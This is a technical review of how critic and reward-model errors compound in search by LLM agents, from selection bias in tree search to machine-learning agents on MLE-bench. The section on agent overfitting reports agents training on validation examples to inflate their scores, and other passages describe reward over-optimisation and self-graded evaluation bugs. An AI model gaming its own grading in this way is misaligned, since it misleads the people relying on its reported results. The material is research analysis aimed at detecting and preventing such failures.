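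Predictions of what each action would do can also make a critic more accurate. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, adding them raised the accuracy of a trained 7-billion-parameter critic from 82.0% to 89.4% on the same benchmark. In a separate test with GPT-4o as both agent and critic, task success rose from 13.9% with a single proposed action to 21.8% with a choice of five, and to 28.5% when the critic also saw the predictions.

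A critic with accuracy below 90% can therefore still be useful for choosing the next action. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with WebArbiter as the critic raised task success by 16 points, although their pairwise accuracy differed by less than seven points. Web-Shepherd's result is harder to explain, because it had the lowest accuracy in the table but a higher success rate than GPT-4o-mini. That success rate comes from the original *Web-Shepherd* experiments, which appear from the percentages to have used a slightly different set of tasks, so the set-up may explain part of the gap.

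## How search magnifies a critic's errors

A critic that chooses among five actions has at most four chances per step to overrate a wrong one. A tree search scores dozens of states and favours those with high scores, so it tends to select states the critic has overrated. The critic is as accurate as before, but its average error is larger for the states the search keeps than for all the states it scored.

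### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose ten actions are equally good, each with a true value of 0.50, and the critic's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.65 because it belongs to the action with the largest upward error. With two actions the highest score averages 0.56, and with a hundred it averages 0.75. This selection bias grows with the number of candidates and the size of the errors.

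The bias costs nothing when all the candidates are equally good. It does harm when there are many wrong candidates and few right ones, because the best wrong score rises with the number of wrong candidates. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used this to estimate how many candidates a critic can handle. In their model, the score of candidate $i$ is its true quality plus an error,

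$$R_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. One candidate is correct and has quality $\mu_c$. The other $n-1$ are wrong and have quality $\mu_w$, which is lower by $\Delta$.

The correct candidate's score averages $\mu_c$. The highest of the wrong scores averages about $\mu_w + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, a standard approximation for the largest of many normal draws. The correct candidate therefore stays ahead on average as long as

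$$\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}.$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Under the same assumptions, the table also shows how often the critic scores the correct candidate above a single wrong one, and how often the correct candidate comes first among $\hat n$.

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Correct beats one wrong candidate | $\hat n$ | Correct comes first among $\hat n$ |
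|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | about 3 | 63% |
| 1.81 | 90% | about 6 | 71% |
| 2.33 | 95% | about 16 | 70% |
| 3 | 98% | about 91 | 69% |

By this formula, a critic with 90% accuracy, which tree search needed in Chen and colleagues' experiments, can handle about six candidates at a time. Small improvements in accuracy raise this limit a great deal.

Beyond $\hat n$ the critic's choice becomes unreliable, but Dalal and colleagues' model doesn't support their description of $\hat n$ as the point beyond which search makes results worse. With $\Delta/\sigma = 1$ and 16 candidates, far above the limit of three, the correct candidate still scores highest 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Taking the top score is better than picking at random as long as the errors are independent and the correct candidate scores higher on average. Search does worse than no search only if the critic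 systematically scores wrong candidates above the correct one.

### A weak and a stronger critic on the same questions

Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. With a beam width of $k$, the program keeps $k$ partial solutions and samples $k$ next steps for each, so a width of 4 gives 16 candidates to choose from. They compared two ways of scoring candidates. One was perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns its own text a higher probability, and the search favoured solutions with low perplexity. The other score came from Math-Shepherd, a process reward model (PRM) for mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

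| Model | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

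With perplexity, a width of 4 did not improve Qwen's score, and it lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. These losses are uncertain, since the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 and 2.7 points. With the PRM, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

The experiment shows that the choice of critic can decide whether search helps, but it doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$. They inferred from the results that the width limit is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. They tried no width above 4 because each run on a single subject already took about a week on one GPU. They therefore haven't observed the decline they predict for a PRM at larger widths.

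If the losses with perplexity are real, a systematic preference could explain them, but independent errors can't. For instance, a model may assign lower perplexity to a common misconception than to the correct explanation.

A small gap between the two best scores is a simple warning sign. When Mistral answered biology questions with perplexity as the score, the gap was below 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. In one case, the search dropped the correct path because its score was lower by 0.009. A designer can check these gaps without knowing the correct answers, using a small trial before running a wider search.

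### What averaging can and can't correct

Beam search acts on single scores, but MCTS averages the scores from many visits to a branch. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, write the critic's score for a partial solution $\tau$ as

$$\hat V(\tau) = V(\tau) + \beta(\tau) + \varepsilon(\tau),$$

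where $V$ is the true value, $\beta$ is a systematic bias and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Averaging $m$ scores divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt m$. If the critic overrates every state in a branch by the same amount, averaging leaves that bias as it was.

Suppose branch A has a true value of 0.60, branch B has a true value of 0.50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.20. In the second case below, the critic also overrates every state in B by 0.15, perhaps because B's pages look like an order confirmation.

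| Scores averaged per branch | B ahead of A, noise only | B ahead of A, noise and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 57% |
| 16 | 8% | 76% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 96% |

More visits make the averages more precise, so the right choice becomes almost certain when the critic's only errors are noise. But averaging does not remove the bias, which makes the wrong choice almost certain as visits increase. Additional search can therefore lead to worse choices.

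In a language-model tree, averaging also removes less noise than the table suggests. The states in a branch share most of their text, so a critic that scores an early step wrongly will probably repeat the error in all of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their average never falls below 71% of a single error's, however many visits the branch gets.

UCT doesn't distribute its visits evenly. It visits a branch more often after a lucky first score, and the new scores tend to bring the branch's average down. But it makes few visits to a branch with an unlucky first score, so that low average can persist. Returning the path with the highest single reward, as Hao and colleagues often did, brings back the selection bias that averaging had reduced. Averaging many scores for each page, as Koh and colleagues did, reduces only the random part of the error.

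### Small errors in long plans

Longer tasks require more selections, and each one can go wrong. If a greedy search has a 5% chance at each step of abandoning the last path that could still succeed, it stays on a workable path through 20 steps only 36% of the time. Joo and Klabjan prove a bound of this kind for greedy search and extend it to beam search, where more errors have to coincide before the search loses every good path. MCTS keeps its unexplored branches and can return to one, but only if that branch eventually scores high enough to be selected.

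*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can also build up when no single step looks like a mistake. In its first example, a model writes a string of $H$ letters, choosing *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability each time. A string is valid if it contains no *c*. A perfect critic would give equal scores to adding *a* or *b*. The imperfect critic overrates every string that ends in *a* by a small factor, $1+\varepsilon$. The program picks each letter with probability proportional to the model's probability times the critic's score.

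If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the program picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After $H$ letters, the expected number of extra a's is proportional to $H$ and the random variation in that number to $\sqrt H$, so their ratio grows in proportion to $\sqrt H$. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.37 for 400 and 0.66 for 1,600. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this distance is at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ until it nears its maximum.

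Every string in this example is still valid, so the program's success rate doesn't fall, but the mix of valid strings gets worse. This matters if the goal is varied output, such as a range of software tests, but not if any valid answer will do.

In the second example, the critic's error does reduce the reward. The program writes a string of 0s and 1s, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target is to write a 1 with 73% probability, which balances a higher reward against staying close to the original model. But the critic's score reflects every digit except the newest, so it is the same whether the program adds a 0 or a 1. The program therefore chooses each with 50% probability and gains nothing from the critic. The score reflects the new digit one step later, but a program that only moves forward can't use that information.

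A late critic is a realistic problem for agents, which is why LATS scores an action only after seeing its result.

### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB ("value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking"), lets the program delete its latest step. VGB treats writing as a random walk on the tree of partial outputs. At each move, it stays where it is with 50% probability. Otherwise it chooses between the next steps and the parent with these weights:

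- Each possible next step has a weight equal to the model's probability for it times the critic's score for the result.
- The parent has a weight equal to the critic's score for the current state.

A state's value is the average value of its continuations, so with a perfect critic, the total weight of the next steps equals the weight of the parent. In the middle of the tree, the walk therefore steps forward and back equally often. An overrated state scores higher than its continuations, so the walk is more likely to step back from it.

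This corrects for the critic's delay. After the program adds a 0, the score of the current state doesn't yet reflect it, but the scores of the next steps do, and they are lower. When the walk moves, it goes back 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% of the time after a 1. Over many moves, it removes more 0s than 1s.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distribution of VGB's finished outputs can be made as close as desired to the target distribution under two assumptions. The critic's error on every partial output must stay within a fixed factor, and the program must have the exact final reward. A critic that gives zero to a state from which success is still possible breaks the first assumption. Under a weaker assumption about the critic's average error, the proof guarantees only that VGB gives most good outputs a reasonable chance of appearing, and a final selection step still has to find them.

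VGB's main drawback is the number of moves it needs. In the first version analysed, the total work to finish an output grows roughly with the cube of its length, so doubling the length takes about eight times the work. A known modification reduces this to the square. VGB also has to undo steps freely, which many agents can't do.

The experiments used small models and short outputs. On the three-letter task with a trained critic, VGB stayed closer to the target than the forward-only method, especially for long strings. On a task where the critic couldn't learn the values at many positions, VGB found a valid answer in less time. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote tests for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92.2 to 69.8. The types of object in the tests and the share of distinct tests were about the same for both methods. The same model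 wrote more coherent sentences without the letter "e" with VGB, as rated by GPT-4o-mini.

To save time, these experiments stopped at the first finished output, a shortcut the proofs don't cover. Rohatgi and colleagues say that the benefits largely came with additional computation. They didn't test VGB on agents that use tools or compare it with MCTS. Still, the argument suggests that backtracking helps in a search tree by letting the search use later scores to correct an earlier one.

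### More search, less advantage

Researchers first studied this problem systematically in a simpler setting, the choice among finished answers. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton examined reward over-optimisation, in which answers keep scoring higher on an imperfect reward model but stop getting better. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes and reuses their set-up. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges, and smaller reward models are trained on its preferences. Researchers then either sample $n$ answers and keep the one that a small model scores highest, or train the language model to raise that score. As the optimisation continues, the small model's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and often falls later. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

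Choosing among finished answers applies the critic once. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search, where the critic chooses at every step, with independent sampling that produces the same number of finished solutions. The critics were a PRM and an outcome value model, which predicts the chance of reaching the right answer. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows how many points of coverage beam search gained or lost relative to independent sampling with DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty.

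| Critic | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search was better at every difficulty level with one finished solution but worse at every level with 32. The largest losses came on the harder problems, where search should be most useful, and losses were larger still when the critic's training data left out the level being tested. Search also generated eight candidates per step for every path it kept, so comparing methods at equal numbers of finished solutions understates how much computation it used.

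In 77 to 89% of the failed searches analysed, the model had produced a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but at some step the critic ranked all such solutions so low that the search discarded them. This analysis covered only the outcome value model.

Independent sampling achieves better coverage at large budgets, because 32 independent solutions are more varied than 32 solutions kept by the same selection process. Coverage is the right measure when an exact checker can pick out a correct solution, as in theorem proving. Without such a checker, the program also has to choose one answer.

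In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the accuracy of that one answer on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a matching PRM.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among 8 | 71.4% |
| Best of 8 by the PRM's final score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 paths | 71.9% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
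| Best next step out of 6 | 71.6% |
| Best next step out of 20 | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 answers correct | 79.8% |

MCTS was not significantly worse than choosing among eight finished answers, but it generated considerably more text. More than tripling the number of candidates per step did not improve the results. The last row shows that the model often wrote a correct answer that the PRM did not pick.

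The PRM's scores correlated better with correctness near the end of a solution (about 0.5) than ten steps earlier (0.37). This MCTS avoided the less reliable early scores by playing each state to the end and averaging the PRM's scores for the finished solutions. Greedy best-first search relied on the early scores most, because it always expands the highest-scoring state anywhere in the tree. It did far worse than the other methods, but it also finished fewer solutions, so selection bias may not fully explain the gap.

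These experiments mostly kept the budget fixed. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) gives more direct evidence about MCTS with a learned value model. In AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K and Game of 24, accuracy fell once the number of simulations passed a moderate level, even though the search explored more of the tree. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, calls such declines "inverse inference scaling" and attributes them to a mismatch between the reward model's training data and what the policy produces.

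All of this evidence comes from mathematics and number puzzles. On web tasks, the success rate of Koh and colleagues' agent was still rising at 20 states per search, the largest budget they tried, which may be too small to reveal a decline.

### Selecting less strictly

One remedy is to make selection less strict without changing the critic. Yu and colleagues chose which candidates to keep at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. A medium level of randomness raised the share of steps at which at least one workable candidate survived. The increase was 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, 5.4 on MATH, and 10.3 to 11.8 when the critic hadn't trained on problems of the same difficulty. Completing each partial solution once and scoring the result helped less, adding 1.7 to 6.0 points. They measured these gains only at the selection steps, so the effect on final answers is unknown.

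Joo and Klabjan select candidates that differ from each other. Their reasoning is that a critic that overrates one solution will probably overrate similar ones too. To choose $m$ candidates, their method maximises

$$s^\top q - B\sqrt{q^\top K q},$$

where $q$ marks the chosen candidates, $s$ contains their scores, $K$ contains their pairwise similarities, and $B$ reflects how large the critic's errors may be. Suppose two nearly identical solutions score 0.80 and 0.79, and a completely different one scores 0.74. With $B = 0.2$, the similar pair is worth 1.59 − 0.40 = 1.19, and the best-scoring solution together with the different one is worth 1.54 − 0.28 = 1.26. The method keeps the second pair, so one shared error can't eliminate every alternative.

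This improved PRM-guided search by 17 to 35% on average without retraining, and it beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. It protects against errors that similar solutions share, but it doesn't help if the critic underrates every correct approach.

### Using several critics

Another remedy is to use several critics and distrust their scores where they differ. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

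Suppose answer A gets 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, while answer B gets 0.55 from all five. A has the higher mean (0.56 against 0.55) because of a single high score, but B has the higher minimum (0.55 against 0.40). With a penalty weight of 0.5, the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues, A's score falls to about 0.545, slightly below B's 0.55.

They let the program choose among up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean training labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, while using the lowest score or penalising variance did not. When they trained the language model against the ensemble, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent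 over-optimisation.

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it, which is why the critics in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* gave no warning. Coste and colleagues also scored finished answers, and nobody has shown that the same gains carry over to MCTS, where five critics would require five scoring calls at every node.

A tree search can also benefit from doing the opposite and rewarding uncertainty. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) runs a PRM several times with different parts of its network switched off, measures how much the scores vary, and adds a bonus where they vary most. This sends the search to states where the PRM is least certain. It makes sense to reward uncertainty while the program can still gather information and to penalize it when the program has to commit to an answer.

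Dalal and colleagues propose subtracting the estimated selection bias from the best score, but they haven't tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score at a step doesn't change their ranking, so the correction could help only when the program compares winners from groups of different sizes or decides whether to search more widely.

### Letting a separate check decide

When a reliable check takes too many resources to run on every candidate, the critic can decide what to check first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) works out when a check is worth running. Suppose generating and scoring an answer takes 1 unit of resources and checking it takes 10. One answer in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of being correct, while the others have a 2% chance. Finding a correct answer takes about 162 units on average if every answer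 is checked. It takes an average of 40 if only high-scoring answers are checked, because each one takes 10 units to find and 10 to check, and half of them are correct.

In practice, these probabilities are unknown. Dughmi and colleagues' method, ADAP, starts with a few answers, checks those with the highest scores, and keeps increasing how many it generates and checks until an answer passes. They tested it on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. They compared it with fixed policies, which always generate and check the same numbers of answers. ADAP solved every problem, and the most efficient fixed policy that also did so used an average of 2.9 times as much computation as ADAP on HMMT and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench. With the same average computation as ADAP, the best fixed policy succeeded in 74.4% of trials on HMMT and 88%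 on LiveCodeBench.

These figures cover only problems where the model had produced at least one correct answer. On a problem the model can't solve, ADAP would continue until someone stopped it. The checks were also exact, using known answers and hidden tests, which an agent rarely has in everyday work.

ADAP's guarantee assumes that answers with higher scores are at least as likely to pass. Severe over-optimisation breaks this assumption, because the critic then mistakenly gives its highest scores to bad answers. The check would still reject those answers, but the program would have to run it on each one. Because ADAP works with finished answers, it also can't recover a good branch that a tree search abandoned.

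## Machine-learning agents: a measured reward that is still not the goal

Agents rarely have an exact check in everyday work, but an agent that builds prediction models comes close. It can train a model and score it on held-out labelled examples, without relying on a language model's judgment. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues used such scores to guide three kinds of search and measured how often the scores led the agent to submit the wrong program.

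They tested their agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions, mostly using a subset of 22 called MLE-bench Lite. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), the benchmark splits each competition's training data into new training data and a hidden test set, then compares the agent's test score with the human leaderboard. The agent earns a medal if its score reaches at least the bronze threshold. *AceGRPO* (2026) explains that the new split is for competitions that never released their test data and usually reserves 10% for testing. For those competitions, the comparison is approximate because the human scores come from different test data.

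*MARS* (2026), which presents another agent for these tasks, defines the goal as finding the program $s$ that maximises $f(s, D_{\text{test}}, M)$, its score on the test data under the competition's metric $M$. The agent can't see the test data, so it maximises $f(s, D_{\text{val}}, M)$, the program's score on validation data, instead.

### A complete program at every node

Toledo and colleagues divide an agent into a search policy and a set of operators. The search policy selects an existing program, and an operator turns it into a new one, usually by prompting a language model. "Draft" writes a first solution, "debug" repairs a broken one, "improve" changes a working one, and "crossover" combines two. A further operator, "memory", selects which earlier attempts the model is shown.

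Each program trains a model and prints its five-fold cross-validation score, the average of the model's scores when each fifth of the training data is held out in turn. This score is the reward, and it is dense because every working program gets one. But a single program may take four hours to run, and the whole search has 24 hours on one GPU.

The greedy policy, which comes from the earlier baseline agent AIDE, always improves the program with the highest score. The evolutionary policy keeps a fixed number of programs, picks parents with probability proportional to their scores, and replaces the weakest programs with the offspring. The MCTS policy selects a leaf by UCT and creates five children from it. Every node is already a finished solution, so the search needs no rollouts and backs up the validation score directly. It also rescales all scores so that the lowest seen so far is 0 and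 the highest is 1, which makes one exploration constant (0.25) suitable for every competition. All the agents submit the program with the highest validation score.

### How much the search contributed

The headline result is a rise in the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. The more detailed comparisons show where improvements came from:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
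|---|---|---|---|
| Software environment | AIDE, o1-preview | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| Operators | greedy policy, DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Greedy policy replaced by MCTS | new operators, DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5% | 47% |
| More reasoning and better infrastructure | greedy policy, new operators, o3 | 47.7% | 55.0% |

With DeepSeek-R1, the new operators account for 5.7 of the 7.2 points gained, and MCTS accounts for the other 1.5. These operators prompt the model to write simple programs first and more complex ones later, show it only closely related attempts when it drafts or improves a program, and encourage longer reasoning. With AIDE's original operators, neither MCTS nor evolutionary search did better than the greedy policy, and changing the exploration constant made little difference.

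The gain from MCTS could easily be chance. A later result on the same tasks, with 20 runs per task, has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the results in the second and third rows are about as precise, a difference between them has a standard error of about 2.1 points, which is more than the gain from MCTS and much less than the gain from the operators. With o3, greedy search and MCTS won medals at about the same rate. The last row suggests that the headline 47.7% came from a greedy agent.

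The effect may be small partly because the trees are small. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) points out that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish may evaluate only 1 to 20 programs a day on the heaviest tasks. Twenty programs amount to four MCTS expansions, so UCT has very few nodes to choose between.

Greedy search also did well in *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six agents on 18 research tasks. A simple hill-climber nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks with many ways to improve a solution, and broader search on tasks with few.

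Scores have risen a great deal since 2025. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports medals on 17 of the 22 Lite tasks (77.3%), though it notes that differences under five points are within the noise.

### What choosing by test score would add

To measure the cost of relying on validation scores, Toledo and colleagues let some searches use the hidden test scores. In one version, the search ran normally but the test score decided which program to submit. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, several times the difference between MCTS and greedy search. In the other version, test scores also guided the search:

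| Agent | Gain from test scores throughout | Share obtained by changing only the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS, new operators | 9.4 points | all |
| Evolutionary, new operators | 12.4 points | all |
| Greedy, new operators | 15 points | more than 60% |
| Greedy, AIDE's operators | 16.6 points | more than 60% |

MCTS and evolutionary search had therefore found programs good enough for a medal and then submitted something else. Greedy search lost more before the final selection, probably because it keeps building on whichever program has the highest validation score. If that score is misleading, later programs inherit the mistake. Broader search may partly protect against a faulty reward even when it barely raises the medal rate.

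These gains are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because the program is chosen and graded on the same test set. The highest of several test scores is partly luck, as is a critic's highest score, and a selection rule without access to the test set could not obtain that part of the gain.

Submitting several programs has a similar effect. When Toledo and colleagues took the three programs with the highest validation scores and counted the best test result, performance improved by about 10%. This helps in a competition that accepts several entries, but someone who can deploy only one model still has to choose. The same caution applies to *ScienceFlow* (2026), which reports a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 MLE-bench tasks and calls this measure descriptive.

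The gap between validation and test results grew as the search went on. Over 24 hours, AIDE's medal rate kept rising when measured by validation scores, while the true rate levelled off and then fell slightly. In 90-hour runs, MCTS and greedy search with the new operators improved together for about 50 hours. MCTS then got worse, while greedy search reached about 53% before it also declined. Validation results for both methods were still rising during these declines.

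### Overfitting or evaluation noise

Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting, which would usually mean that the agent had adapted its programs to peculiarities of the validation examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a Meta team that includes many of the same researchers, suspected that the cause was the way the scores were produced.

In the 2025 experiments, each program calculated its own reward. The language model wrote the evaluation code along with the rest of the program, and GPT-4o read the output to extract the score. The programs could split the data differently and contain different mistakes. For example, a program might replace each shop's name with the shop's average sales, calculated before setting aside the validation rows. The averages would then include sales from those rows, and the score would be too high. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found evaluation bugs that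 gave a perfect score whatever the data.

Such errors do more harm in a longer search. If 1% of programs have a bug that produces a perfect score, the chance that at least one program has it is 39% among 50 programs and 87% among 200. The agent submits the program with the highest score, so it will submit a buggy program if there is even one. Because MCTS rescales the scores, the bug also makes UCT give less weight to real differences. If genuine scores run from 0.80 to 0.90 and a bug produces 1.00, the rescaled gap between the best and worst genuine programs shrinks from 1 to 0.5.

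Honest scores can also be hard to compare if programs test themselves on different examples. Suppose two programs have true accuracies of 90% and 91%, and each uses a different set of 1,000 examples. The worse program scores higher about 22% of the time. If both use the same 1,000 examples, and exactly one of them is right on 4% of these, the worse program scores higher about 6% of the time. Using the same split helps less with full cross-validation, because every example is tested once however the data is divided, but programs that divide the data differently still train different models.

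AIRA2 therefore takes the evaluation away from the agent. Its "hidden consistent evaluation" splits the labelled data once, at random. The agent trains on 80%. A separate process scores every program on another 10%, whose labels the agent never sees, and returns only the score. The last 10% is kept out of the search and used only to choose which program to submit.

The researchers tested this on 30 MLE-bench competitions with Gemini 3.0 Pro, an evolutionary search and eight GPUs. The table gives the average percentile rank, which is the percentage of leaderboard competitors the agent would have beaten.

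| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Programs report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent attempts, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Performance stopped improving after the first day with self-reported scores but kept rising with hidden consistent evaluation. The difference was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 according to the paper's table, or 13.0 and 18.4 according to its text. Most of the difference had appeared after three hours, by which time eight GPUs had done as much work as one GPU does in a day. Unreliable scores therefore hurt the search well before any decline became visible.

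The strongest evidence against ordinary overfitting is that programs chosen on the 10% of examples used for searching kept getting better on the test set. If the agent had adapted to those examples, the chosen programs should have got worse over time. Choosing on the untouched 10% instead made only a marginal difference. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring every program in the same way outside the agent's control, and very little from keeping separate data for the final choice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the fixed split from that of preventing bugs or leaks, because both changed together.

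Once the scores were reliable, evolutionary search beat independent attempts by 7.8 points after 24 hours and 10.8 after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that evaluation noise had confounded the earlier finding that search policies hardly mattered. They didn't test MCTS under the new evaluation, so we don't know whether it would gain as much.

### When an agent does overfit

A study with larger validation sets supports the noise explanation. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu gave Claude-based agents eight tasks, from modeling census data to training language models. The agents could submit models for scoring but couldn't see the validation examples. They made up to several hundred attempts, and their validation results stayed close to their results on a separate, untouched sample.

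The agents did just as well when the feedback was a single bit, which told them only whether a model beat the best one so far. This restriction also puts a mathematical limit on overfitting. After $j$ improvements in at most $T$ attempts, the agent has learned nothing from the validation data except when the improvements happened. The first attempt always counts as one, so there are $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible histories. With $n$ validation examples, the gap between measured and true accuracy is at most

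$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

except with a small probability $\delta_j$ that the designer chooses. For 50 attempts, 5,000 examples and an overall error probability of 5%, the limit is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The gaps that Bertran and colleagues observed were at most 1.9 points. With only 500 examples, the same formula gives 7.5 and 14.9 points, so the guarantee says little about small Kaggle datasets.

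Overfitting appeared when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. Some agents then trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the untouched sample. To detect this, Bertran and colleagues summarised the agent's strategy in at most 128 tokens and asked a fresh agent to reproduce it from the training data alone. The fresh agent failed to match the validation result at every one of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

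The agents in the 2025 experiments also had access to the labels of their own validation data, though nobody told them to exploit this. Hiding the labels removes the easiest way to overfit, but many rounds of feedback can still gradually fit the program to one sample. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that this could become a problem with more computation.

### What carries over to critics

Even with hidden consistent evaluation, AIRA2 would have gained about four more percentile points after 24 hours if it had selected by test score. Some of this gap is luck that no selection rule could capture, and some is ordinary variation between samples. Replacing a language-model judge with a measurement removes the judge's errors, but the measurement still comes from a validation sample rather than the test set. The test score also may not reflect what a user wants, since a model can win a medal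 and still be too slow to use or fail on next year's data.

Parts of the remedy should also work for a prompted critic. A designer can give every branch the same grading instructions, keep the agent from writing or editing anything that determines its grade, and use a different critic for the final choice. The single-bit result suggests that finely graded scores are unnecessary if the critic can reliably detect an improvement, at least when every candidate is a finished program.

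The remaining error is harder to measure for a critic than for a measured reward. For the reward, the designer can set aside more labelled examples and score the chosen program on them in one more run. Finding how far a critic has overrated an unfinished attempt requires playing that attempt to the end, usually many times, and checking the outcomes.
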